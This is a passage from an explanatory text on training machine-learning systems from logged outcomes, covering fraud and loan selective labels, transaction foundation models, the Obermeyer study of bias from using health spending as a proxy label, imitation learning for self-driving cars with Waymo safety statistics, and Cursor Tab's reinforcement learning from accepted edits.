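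The company can now estimate that its system catches 20 of 25 frauds, or 80%, but also refuses 30 honest customers. The estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of ten. A 95% confidence interval for the number of frauds among the 50 runs from 8 to 35.

In the experiment, the company lets through four frauds that it would otherwise have stopped. If each is worth $200, the experiment costs $800, less whatever the company earns from the six honest purchases. A larger sample gives a better estimate but lets more fraud through, and cardholders have to notice and dispute the charges. The company also has to choose the payments at random. If staff approve the ten that look least suspicious, they may find no fraud and wrongly conclude that the other 40 were honest too.

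Stripe, which processes online payments, has used this method. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes adding randomness to Stripe's live system, both to test its fraud models and to collect unbiased data for training new ones. In the invented example, each suspicious payment had a one-in-five chance of getting through, so inverse propensity weighting would give each of the ten outcomes a weight of five in training.

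A new network trained only on payments the old system approved can learn that a risky kind of payment is safe. Suppose the old system blocks large gift-card purchases from new accounts unless an employee phones the buyer and confirms their identity. Every such purchase in the approved data is honest because the employee screened out the thieves. A network trained on that data may learn that large gift-card purchases from new accounts are safe. If the company then replaces both the old system and the phone calls with this network, it will approve thieves' purchases.

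The company wants to know P(fraud | x), the probability that a payment with details x is fraudulent. It can learn only P(fraud | x, approved) from the approved payments. These probabilities can differ greatly if approval depends on something missing from x, such as a phone call.

### Loans never granted

Lenders have the same problem on a larger scale. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment records for the applicants it refuses. They may include many who would have repaid.

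A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this would cost much more than letting a few card payments through. If it lends $10,000 to each of 100 such applicants and 30 of them default before repaying anything, it loses $300,000. Those 30 people also end up with debts they can't pay. The lender might have to wait a year or more for the outcomes, and the economy may have changed by then. Smaller loans would cost less, but repaying a $500 loan is weak evidence that the same person could repay $10,000.

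Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way to compare a model with human decision-makers without such an experiment. Their method, contraction, uses the differences in leniency among those decision-makers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 loan applicants to each of its officers. A lenient officer approves 900, of whom 45 default, and a stricter officer approves 800, of whom 32 default.

To compare a network with the stricter officer, the researcher starts with the lenient officer's 900 loans, because their outcomes are all known. The network rejects the 100 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 800. If 24 of those 800 borrowers defaulted, the network did better than the stricter officer while approving the same number of people. The researcher does not have to guess what would have happened to the 100 people the lenient officer refused.

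The comparison remains valid even if officers notice things that are missing from the file, such as an applicant's nervous manner, because random assignment gives each officer a similar mix of people. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method can't assess loans that a network would make to people the lenient officer turned down, so it can show that a network is better at choosing whom to refuse, but not that it would find good borrowers whom everyone else had overlooked.

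*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) takes the opposite approach and uses cases where experts agree. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, it proposes adding those cases to the training data with the label that their decisions imply. This assumes that consistent experts are usually right. It might work well for the gift-card purchases, but in lending it could teach the network a prejudice that all the officers share, because their refusals would be used to label applicants as bad risks.

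### Pretraining on payment histories

Fraud and default are rare, so even a large bank has few positive labels compared with the number of payments it stores. In 2025 and 2026 several financial companies published work on transaction foundation models, which learn from payment histories without fraud or credit labels. Developers then fit the pretrained network to the labels they have.

Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues built the most detailed of these systems for the financial company Revolut and describe it in *PRAGMA* (2026). The training data covers 26 million users in 111 countries and 24 billion events over 25 months. Besides payments, the events include trades, messages from the company and app screens that users visited.

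PRAGMA breaks every event into tokens, each of which combines a field name, a value and a time, such as "type: card payment" at 19:20 on a Sunday. It sorts numbers into ranges, each with its own token, so two similar amounts will usually share a token or have neighbouring ones. Ordinary language models split a number into digits, which obscures its size.

It also compresses time. If t is the number of seconds between an event and the most recent one, the network receives

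8 ln(1 + t/8).

This gives about 1.8 for two seconds, 74 for a day and 121 for a year. The network can therefore distinguish two payments made seconds apart, which may matter for fraud, and still use an event from years earlier.

Pretraining works much like masked autoencoding for images. The program hides individual tokens with a probability of 15%, and whole events and whole types of field with a probability of 10% each, and the network tries to fill them in. Suppose a person shops at a supermarket every Saturday and the program hides one of those purchases. To fill the gap, the network has to learn the person's weekly routine, which can later help it recognise a payment that doesn't fit.

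Developers can then leave the network unchanged and train a simple model on the list of numbers it produces for each customer. Or they can add parameters equal to 2–4% of the network and train those on labels for the task. For credit, the label is whether the customer defaulted within the first 12 months.

Ostroukhov and colleagues tested the second method against models built separately for each task. The table also compares a medium-sized version of PRAGMA (100 million parameters) with the same network trained only on the task's labels. Precision is the share of payments flagged as fraud that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of all frauds the model flags. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random customer who repaid.

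| Task and measure | Largest version against a task-specific model | Medium version with pretraining against the same network without it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default, PR-AUC | +130.2% | +13.0% |
| Credit default, ROC-AUC | +12.4% | +1.6% |
| Fraud, precision | +16.7% | +8.0% |
| Fraud, recall | +64.7% | +17.0% |

Revolut produced these results on its own data, and it publishes only relative changes because it considers the actual scores commercially sensitive. PR-AUC can't exceed 1, so the older credit model must have scored below about 0.43 for a 130.2% increase to be possible. The score could have risen from 0.05 to 0.115 or from 0.4 to 0.92, which would mean very different things for a lender.

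Pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement. On credit default, the medium version's PR-AUC was 98% higher than the task-specific model's and 13% higher than that of the same network without pretraining. The network without pretraining therefore beat the task-specific model by about 75% (1.98 / 1.13 ≈ 1.75). Most of the gain probably came from giving a large network the raw history instead of features chosen by engineers.

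Larger versions of PRAGMA did much better at predicting default but hardly improved at spotting subscriptions that would repeat the next month. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, also points out that making PRAGMA a hundred times larger barely helped with the subscription task.

Revolut also tested what happens when a customer's latest events haven't reached the system before it has to decide on a payment. Removing those events lowered fraud precision and recall by no more than 0.2%. This delay affects the inputs and lasts only as long as the company's computers take to pass on a message. The test did not measure the effect of fraud labels that arrive weeks later.

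Other companies train networks to predict what comes next in a payment history, as a language model predicts the next word. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank describes its model, nuFormer, in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025). According to Ostroukhov and colleagues, Nubank pretrains nuFormer on sequences of transactions, then adds a second network for tables of customer data when fitting it to a task. Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports that a model trained on billions of transactions detected anomalous payments significantly better than one the company already used, though this too is an internal result on company data. Visa researchers describe a second payment model in *TREASURE* (2025).

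Mastercard has announced a similar model but has published no figures for it. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model*, says the company is training it on billions of anonymised transactions and plans to add records of fraud, authorisations and chargebacks. He claims that in tests it was better than standard methods at recognising legitimate purchases that are large and rare, such as a wedding ring, which often trigger false alarms.

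A false alarm is easy to count if the payment went through anyway and nobody disputed it. If the old system declined the payment, the company has to find out in some other way whether the buyer was honest. Pretraining helps a network recognise unusual behaviour, and it can use declined payments as well as approved ones if the company keeps them, but it can't reveal whether a declined payment was fraudulent. Revolut's default labels have the same limit, because only customers who received credit can default on it. A higher score on those labels shows that a model is better at ranking accepted customers, but doesn't show how well it would assess the people Revolut turned down.

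### Health spending as a label for medical need

A label can also be complete, timely and accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-documented example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its inputs, predictions and training label, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

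The algorithm chose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health problems. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to reserve them for the patients who need them most. Insurance records do not include a measure of need, so the developer used a proxy label, the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. The algorithm learned to predict this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, procedures and costs, without using race.

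Cost seemed a reasonable label because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers record spending carefully, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Other developers also chose it. Industry estimates suggested that health systems applied tools of this general kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. Patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

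The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

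To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing the healthiest White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's predictions of cost were nevertheless fair by a common test called calibration. Let R be the risk score and Y the outcome of interest. A score is calibrated across the two groups if

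E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With cost as Y, this was nearly true. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. With illness as Y, it was clearly false. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why passing such a test may not be enough. If the outcome itself reflects unfair treatment, calibration does nothing to stop a model from preserving it.

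The recorded outcome, spending, reflected unequal care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured people can still struggle to get care for reasons such as a lack of transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. They measured the gap in spending but could not determine how much each cause contributed.

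When spending is the label for medical need, a more accurate network does not correct for unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, receives $8,000. A network that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient lower for medical need.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers kept a third of the data out of training, and the table covers the patients in that third who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

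| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the high-risk group almost doubled when the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions. But all three models found patients with high costs and many illnesses, so a developer who looked only at these measures might have considered the models nearly interchangeable.

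The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each band of the original risk score would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 26.9%. Human review was a weak safeguard because the doctors were working from the algorithm's list.

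The researchers reported their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from nearly 3.7 million insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. They kept the same data and training process, and still left out race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

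This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because the label was the main thing that changed. However, the experiment used stored data, and the study does not report whether patients became healthier after a health system adopted the new version.

The new label misses some illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, because a chronic condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it. If unequal access leads to missed diagnoses as well as lower spending, a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate the needs of the people with the least access. Blood tests avoid part of this problem, but only for patients who have been tested.

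Adding more information about each patient can make a proxy label more harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, because training will ignore whatever doesn't help. That argument holds only if the label is what matters. Suppose a developer tests a model on how well it predicts cost, and adds the distance from each patient's home to the nearest clinic. People who live far away get less care and cost less, so the new information improves the predictions. It also lowers the risk scores of remote patients who are just as ill as everyone else, which makes the model worse at finding people who need help.

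Pretraining on medical records, by the method Revolut used for financial ones, would not avoid this problem. A network trained to fill in missing diagnoses, tests and prescriptions would learn what care people usually receive. If patients from a poor district tend to get fewer tests for the same symptoms, the network would fill in fewer tests for them. Even if it predicted the next entry in a record very well, the developer would still have to choose a label for need.

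A health system can check its label by having doctors examine a random sample of patients, including those who seldom visit a doctor, and comparing the findings with the risk scores. Like letting suspicious payments through at random, this collects outcomes that the ordinary log leaves out. The examinations take staff time and money, but they do not require letting a harmful event happen in order to count it.

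## Human driving logs as a teacher for driving networks

Cars fitted with cameras and laser sensors can record the road around them and how the driver steers, brakes and accelerates. These logs already contain the behaviour a driving network should learn, so its developer doesn't need a proxy label like the spending figures in the medical case. In imitation learning, a network trains to do what a person did in the same situation. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the person's action as the right answer, just as ordinary supervised learning treats the label "cat". *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behavioural cloning back to 1964.

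### Steering and speed as labels

In the earlier triple, the sensor data is the situation x, and the driver's steering and speed are the action a. The network gives each possible action a probability π(a | x), and training raises the average, over the actions in the log, of

log π(a | x).

If the driver steered slightly left, a network that gave this action a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 scores −0.11. The score does not depend on the consequence r. If a driver ran a red light and nothing bad happened, the network would learn from that moment just as it would from any other.

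Later frames in the log can also label earlier ones. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained at Waymo, a driverless-car company, to predict where the car will be at ten moments over the next two seconds. The log records where the car actually went, which provides the labels. The later positions of other vehicles and pedestrians also serve as labels for predicting their movements.

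When a logged car crosses into the left lane, the frames from the preceding seconds also become examples of a driver about to change lanes. A network can learn from them what tends to precede a lane change, such as a slow lorry ahead and a gap on the left, without anyone tagging the video.

### Small mistakes on a long drive

A cloned network trains on situations that arose from a person's driving, but on the road it has to handle the ones its own driving creates. If it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the log will have few views from there to learn from, because a person would have corrected the drift sooner. The network's next action is therefore less reliable and may take the car further off course.

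Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, starting with a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Divide a drive into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the network's average error rate, measured in the situations a human expert gets into. The network's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

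T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10. On the expert's route, the network makes an average of Tε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per drive. In the worst case, each mistake comes at the start and spoils all 100 steps, which gives an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 spoiled steps per drive.

The limit is much lower if ε is the error rate in the situations that the network itself gets into. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

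uTε,

which is 0.1 if u = 1. For a drive of 1,000 steps, this limit grows to 1, while the first grows to 1,000. Since 1,000 is the highest cost possible on such a drive, the first bound no longer guarantees anything.

To achieve a low error rate in its own situations, the network needs labels for them. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The network first trains on the expert's driving and then drives itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, the developer adds these answers to the data, and the network trains again on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the method guarantees a network whose extra cost is at most uTε plus a term that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. (Here ε is the average error of the single network that best fits all the situations collected.)

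These limits describe the worst case, and de Haan and colleagues note that careful engineering has made plain behavioural cloning work in several practical problems. The second limit gives the weakest guarantee for the mistakes that do the most harm, because it depends on u. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small, but if the mistake has put the car through a barrier, u can be as large as T, and the second limit is then no better than the first.

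DAgger also needs more than a log, because an expert must supply corrections as explicit labels. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a partly trained network reaches.

### ChauffeurNet

Bansal and colleagues tried to get around this without asking anyone for corrections. They had about 60 days of continuous driving, or 26 to 30 million examples. They also made the task easier by giving the network an 80 by 80 metre map-like view from above, in which a separate system had already drawn the road, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle or person.

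A network trained only to imitate this log stopped correctly at stop signs and red lights and followed its lane, so the log was enough to teach common forms of safe driving. But on narrow streets, the network sometimes got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

The researchers then altered some of the recorded drives. They moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction at the midpoint of a recorded path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original destination. The network could now learn to recover from a drift that a competent driver would rarely allow. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The drawn view made these changes easier, since the researchers only had to move a box in a diagram instead of producing the camera images the car would have recorded from a different position.

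They also added penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty was

(1 / WH) Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y),

where B is the probability that the car will cover a given pixel, Obj is 1 if something else occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. A 0.3 probability of covering a pixel of a parked van adds 0.3 to the sum. The log contained no real collisions, so a network that had learned to stay close to the recorded paths would seldom have incurred this penalty. The artificial collisions kept it useful throughout training.

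The researchers tested five versions of the network in simulation on 20 variations of the parked-car problem. Four of them hit the parked car about half the time, including two that had been trained with both the altered drives and the penalties. The fifth hit it in 10% of cases. This version was not trained to match the human's exact positions, heading and speed on a random half of its examples. It learned from that half only through the penalties and related tasks, although one penalty still discouraged it from leaving the line of the recorded path. Collision penalties evidently worked better when the network wasn't also trained to imitate the human closely on every example. Some variations left too little time to avoid a crash, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often the network would crash on the road.

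The fifth version also returned to its lane in all 20 tests that started it off course, while the pure imitator never did. But when approaching a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. It later drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

On 10,000 examples of recorded driving, the pure imitation model predicted the human's path more accurately than the fifth version did, but it drove worse. A developer who chose between them by these scores would have picked the worse model.

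### Causal confusion

A network can score well on a log by using clues that won't help it drive. Suppose a driver cruises for 80 frames and then brakes for 20 because a pedestrian steps out. A network that repeats the action from the previous frame matches the driver in 99 of the 100 frames, missing only the one where braking starts. If that network drives the car, it cruises for all 100 frames and hits the pedestrian.

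De Haan and colleagues call this kind of error causal misidentification, or causal confusion. Their example is a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network has to rely on another cue, such as a pedestrian, and may drive better despite having less information.

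"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on tasks simpler than driving, including the video game Pong. Two identical networks learned from the same demonstrations, but one network's screen also included a symbol showing the previous move. That network predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

In results reproduced from an earlier study of a realistic driving game, a network that was given the car's recent path had a prediction error of 0.834 on recorded driving, compared with 0.989 for one that was not. When the networks drove, the first averaged 6.49 collisions and the second 3.38. Someone had to intervene an average of 2.94 times with the first and 1.30 times with the second, though the results varied widely between runs.

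Bansal and colleagues encountered the same problem with stop signs. A network that sees its own past movement may learn to stop only if the car is already slowing down, because in recordings the human has always begun to slow down before the sign. When such a network is in control, nobody starts braking, so the car never stops. To fix this, they hid the past movement in half the training examples. They then tested the network in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly in all of them. Changing one feature while holding everything else fixed tests what the network responds to, which a prediction score on a log cannot do.

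De Haan and colleagues made such tests part of training. Each of a situation's n features may or may not influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to work with any of these sets by hiding different features at random, then looked for the set that gave the best driving. They either asked an expert what to do in situations where different sets led the network to different actions, or let the network act using different sets and scored the results. Both methods require information that the original log doesn't contain.

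*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the narrower problem of a network copying its previous action. Its method needs only recorded demonstrations because the researchers know in advance which clue is misleading. The paper also notes that de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments in simplified environments with a misleading clue added on purpose.

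### Crashes missing from the log

Logs of careful driving seldom include the moments before a crash. In 2013, American drivers had about 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. If the 60 days of driving used to train ChauffeurNet averaged 25 miles an hour, they covered 36,000 miles. At the 2013 rate, that distance would involve about 0.07 reported crashes. A log would need to cover about 92 billion miles to include 1,000 deaths.

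A driving log that includes crashes would still be a poor source for imitation. When the driver caused the crash, the log records the action that led to it, and a network that ignores consequences would learn to repeat that action. A developer could use the crash to mark the action as wrong, but the log wouldn't show which other action would have prevented it.

Near misses are more useful than crashes because they record a driver doing something that succeeded. They are also more common, so a large fleet may collect many examples of hard braking for a child who runs into the road. The right action is hardest to learn from logs in situations that are both rare and hard to survive, because few drivers record it.

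Rarity also makes it hard to find out how safe a trained network is. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If a car's chance of causing a death in any given mile is F, its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, we need enough miles without a death for this chance to fall to 5%, which gives

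n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F).

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the margin of error as a share of the estimate is 1.96 / √k, where k is the number of deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths, which would take about 400 years.

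| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and listed simulation among the methods that could supplement test driving.

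### Imitation with a penalty for collisions

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They trained the network in a simulator, where it could crash without hurting anyone. Their log covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. The simulator started from a recorded scene and moved the car according to the network's choices, while the other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements.

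The reward consisted only of penalties. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision term is

min(d − 1, 0).

This is zero at any distance of a metre or more, and −0.6 at 40 centimetres. A similar term discouraged driving within a metre of the edge of the road or beyond it. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate the total future reward that would follow each action, so training could discourage an action before it led to a crash. The full objective was to maximise

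expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | x),

where the second term is behavioural cloning, with a weight of λ. Where the log has many examples of a situation, imitation can guide the network. In unfamiliar situations, the penalties matter more.

To find difficult segments, the researchers trained a classifier on human labels to predict whether one of Waymo's own driving systems would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment again in simulation. The table shows results for four methods, all trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure means the car hit something or left the road, and route progress compares the distance it covered with the human's.

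| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the method that combined imitation with explicit penalties had 38% fewer failures than the next best method. Across all segments, imitation in the simulator did slightly better, though the gap was within the variation between training runs. Log-based training may therefore be enough for ordinary traffic, and explicit penalties may help most where examples are scarce.

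Part of the combined method's advantage may come from more cautious driving, since in the simulator it covered about 9 percentage points less of the route than imitation alone. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, which suggests that the network learned what normal driving looks like from the human log and not from the penalties.

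The researchers also examined 40 simulator failures each from the combined method and imitation. Seven of the combined method's failures involved straying into another lane, compared with none for imitation, and the reward had no penalty for breaking traffic rules. In another 15, a vehicle replaying its recorded path couldn't react and hit the car. Imitation had six such failures. Some of these crashes might not have happened with a human driving the other vehicle, but this can't be tested in a simulator where other traffic doesn't react.

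Collision penalties are practical because a computer can check whether the bounding boxes of two objects overlap, but there is no equally simple test for the harm a chatbot's answer might do.

### Crash records from driverless cars

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough on public roads for their crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had on similar streets, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had an estimated 58. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

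These figures depend on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human figure to include them. Without that correction, by a rough calculation, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Other studies have also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. A July 2026 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human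 drivers*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates for all crashes serious enough to report to the police as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The insurers' researchers had to judge which of Waymo's minor incidents a human driver would have reported, and they counted only 64 driverless crashes that met this standard. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

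The three analyses are good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars operate. The analyses measure the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of streets, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from human driving logs and how much from simulation or explicit safety rules.

Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. The RAND calculation includes deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out, so the comparison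 is imperfect. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

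## Accepted and rejected edits in coding models

A coding model can learn by trial and error from its users because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion with almost no effort, whereas a driving network can't safely learn this way on public roads. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's predicted next change. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to over 400 million requests a day.

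In the earlier triple, the code and the cursor's position are the situation x, the suggestion is the action a, and the programmer's response is the consequence r. Accepting takes a keystroke, but people often reject a suggestion by typing something else, so an engineer has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method. This imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it would add a false rejection to the log.

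### The 25% threshold

Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next change. A coding model therefore has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jain describes an older solution that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used in 2022. A small separate model scored each suggestion based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

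Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions, so it used reinforcement learning. Jain illustrates the reward with a simplified version, which gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A coding model might receive a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should show it only if p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. More generally, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection sets the threshold at t. Developers don't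 have to train a separate model to estimate p.

Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more. GitHub's *The road to better completions* shows why size matters. GitHub tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to predict but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and says a newer model raised that number by 20%.

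### The policy gradient and on-policy data

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model, or policy, chooses partly at random, with probabilities π(a | x). Training then makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The direction in which to change the parameters is the average of

R(x, a) × ∇ log π(a | x),

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(a | x) is the change in the parameters that would most increase the action's probability. A negative reward reverses the direction.

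Tab's reward is 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when they reject it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If Tab shows the same suggestion five times in similar code and programmers accept it once, the rewards add up to 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25, and training makes the suggestion less likely. If they accept it twice, the total is 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and training makes it more likely. Records where Tab showed nothing have no direct effect because their reward is 0. But the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so as bad suggestions become less likely, Tab more often shows no suggestion.

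The formula works only if the average is over on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the current version of the model. Suppose that in some situation the old version suggests A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and an update reverses these shares. The old log has four times as many records of A as of B, so its average applies to the old version, which Cursor is no longer trying to improve. Propensity weighting could correct this by weighting each record of B by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each record of A by 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, but it has the same drawbacks here as with search clicks.

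Cursor releases each new version of its model to users and collects their responses. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Even fresh data can't show whether the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion when Tab showed nothing, just as a bank can't observe whether a payment it declined would have led to a chargeback.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes for the same number of requests, 1,000 suggestions with 300 acceptances would become 790 suggestions with about 303 acceptances. Programmers would then accept about as many suggestions as before and reject about 210 fewer. All performance figures for Tab, and for the Composer model described below, come from Cursor itself.

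### Composer

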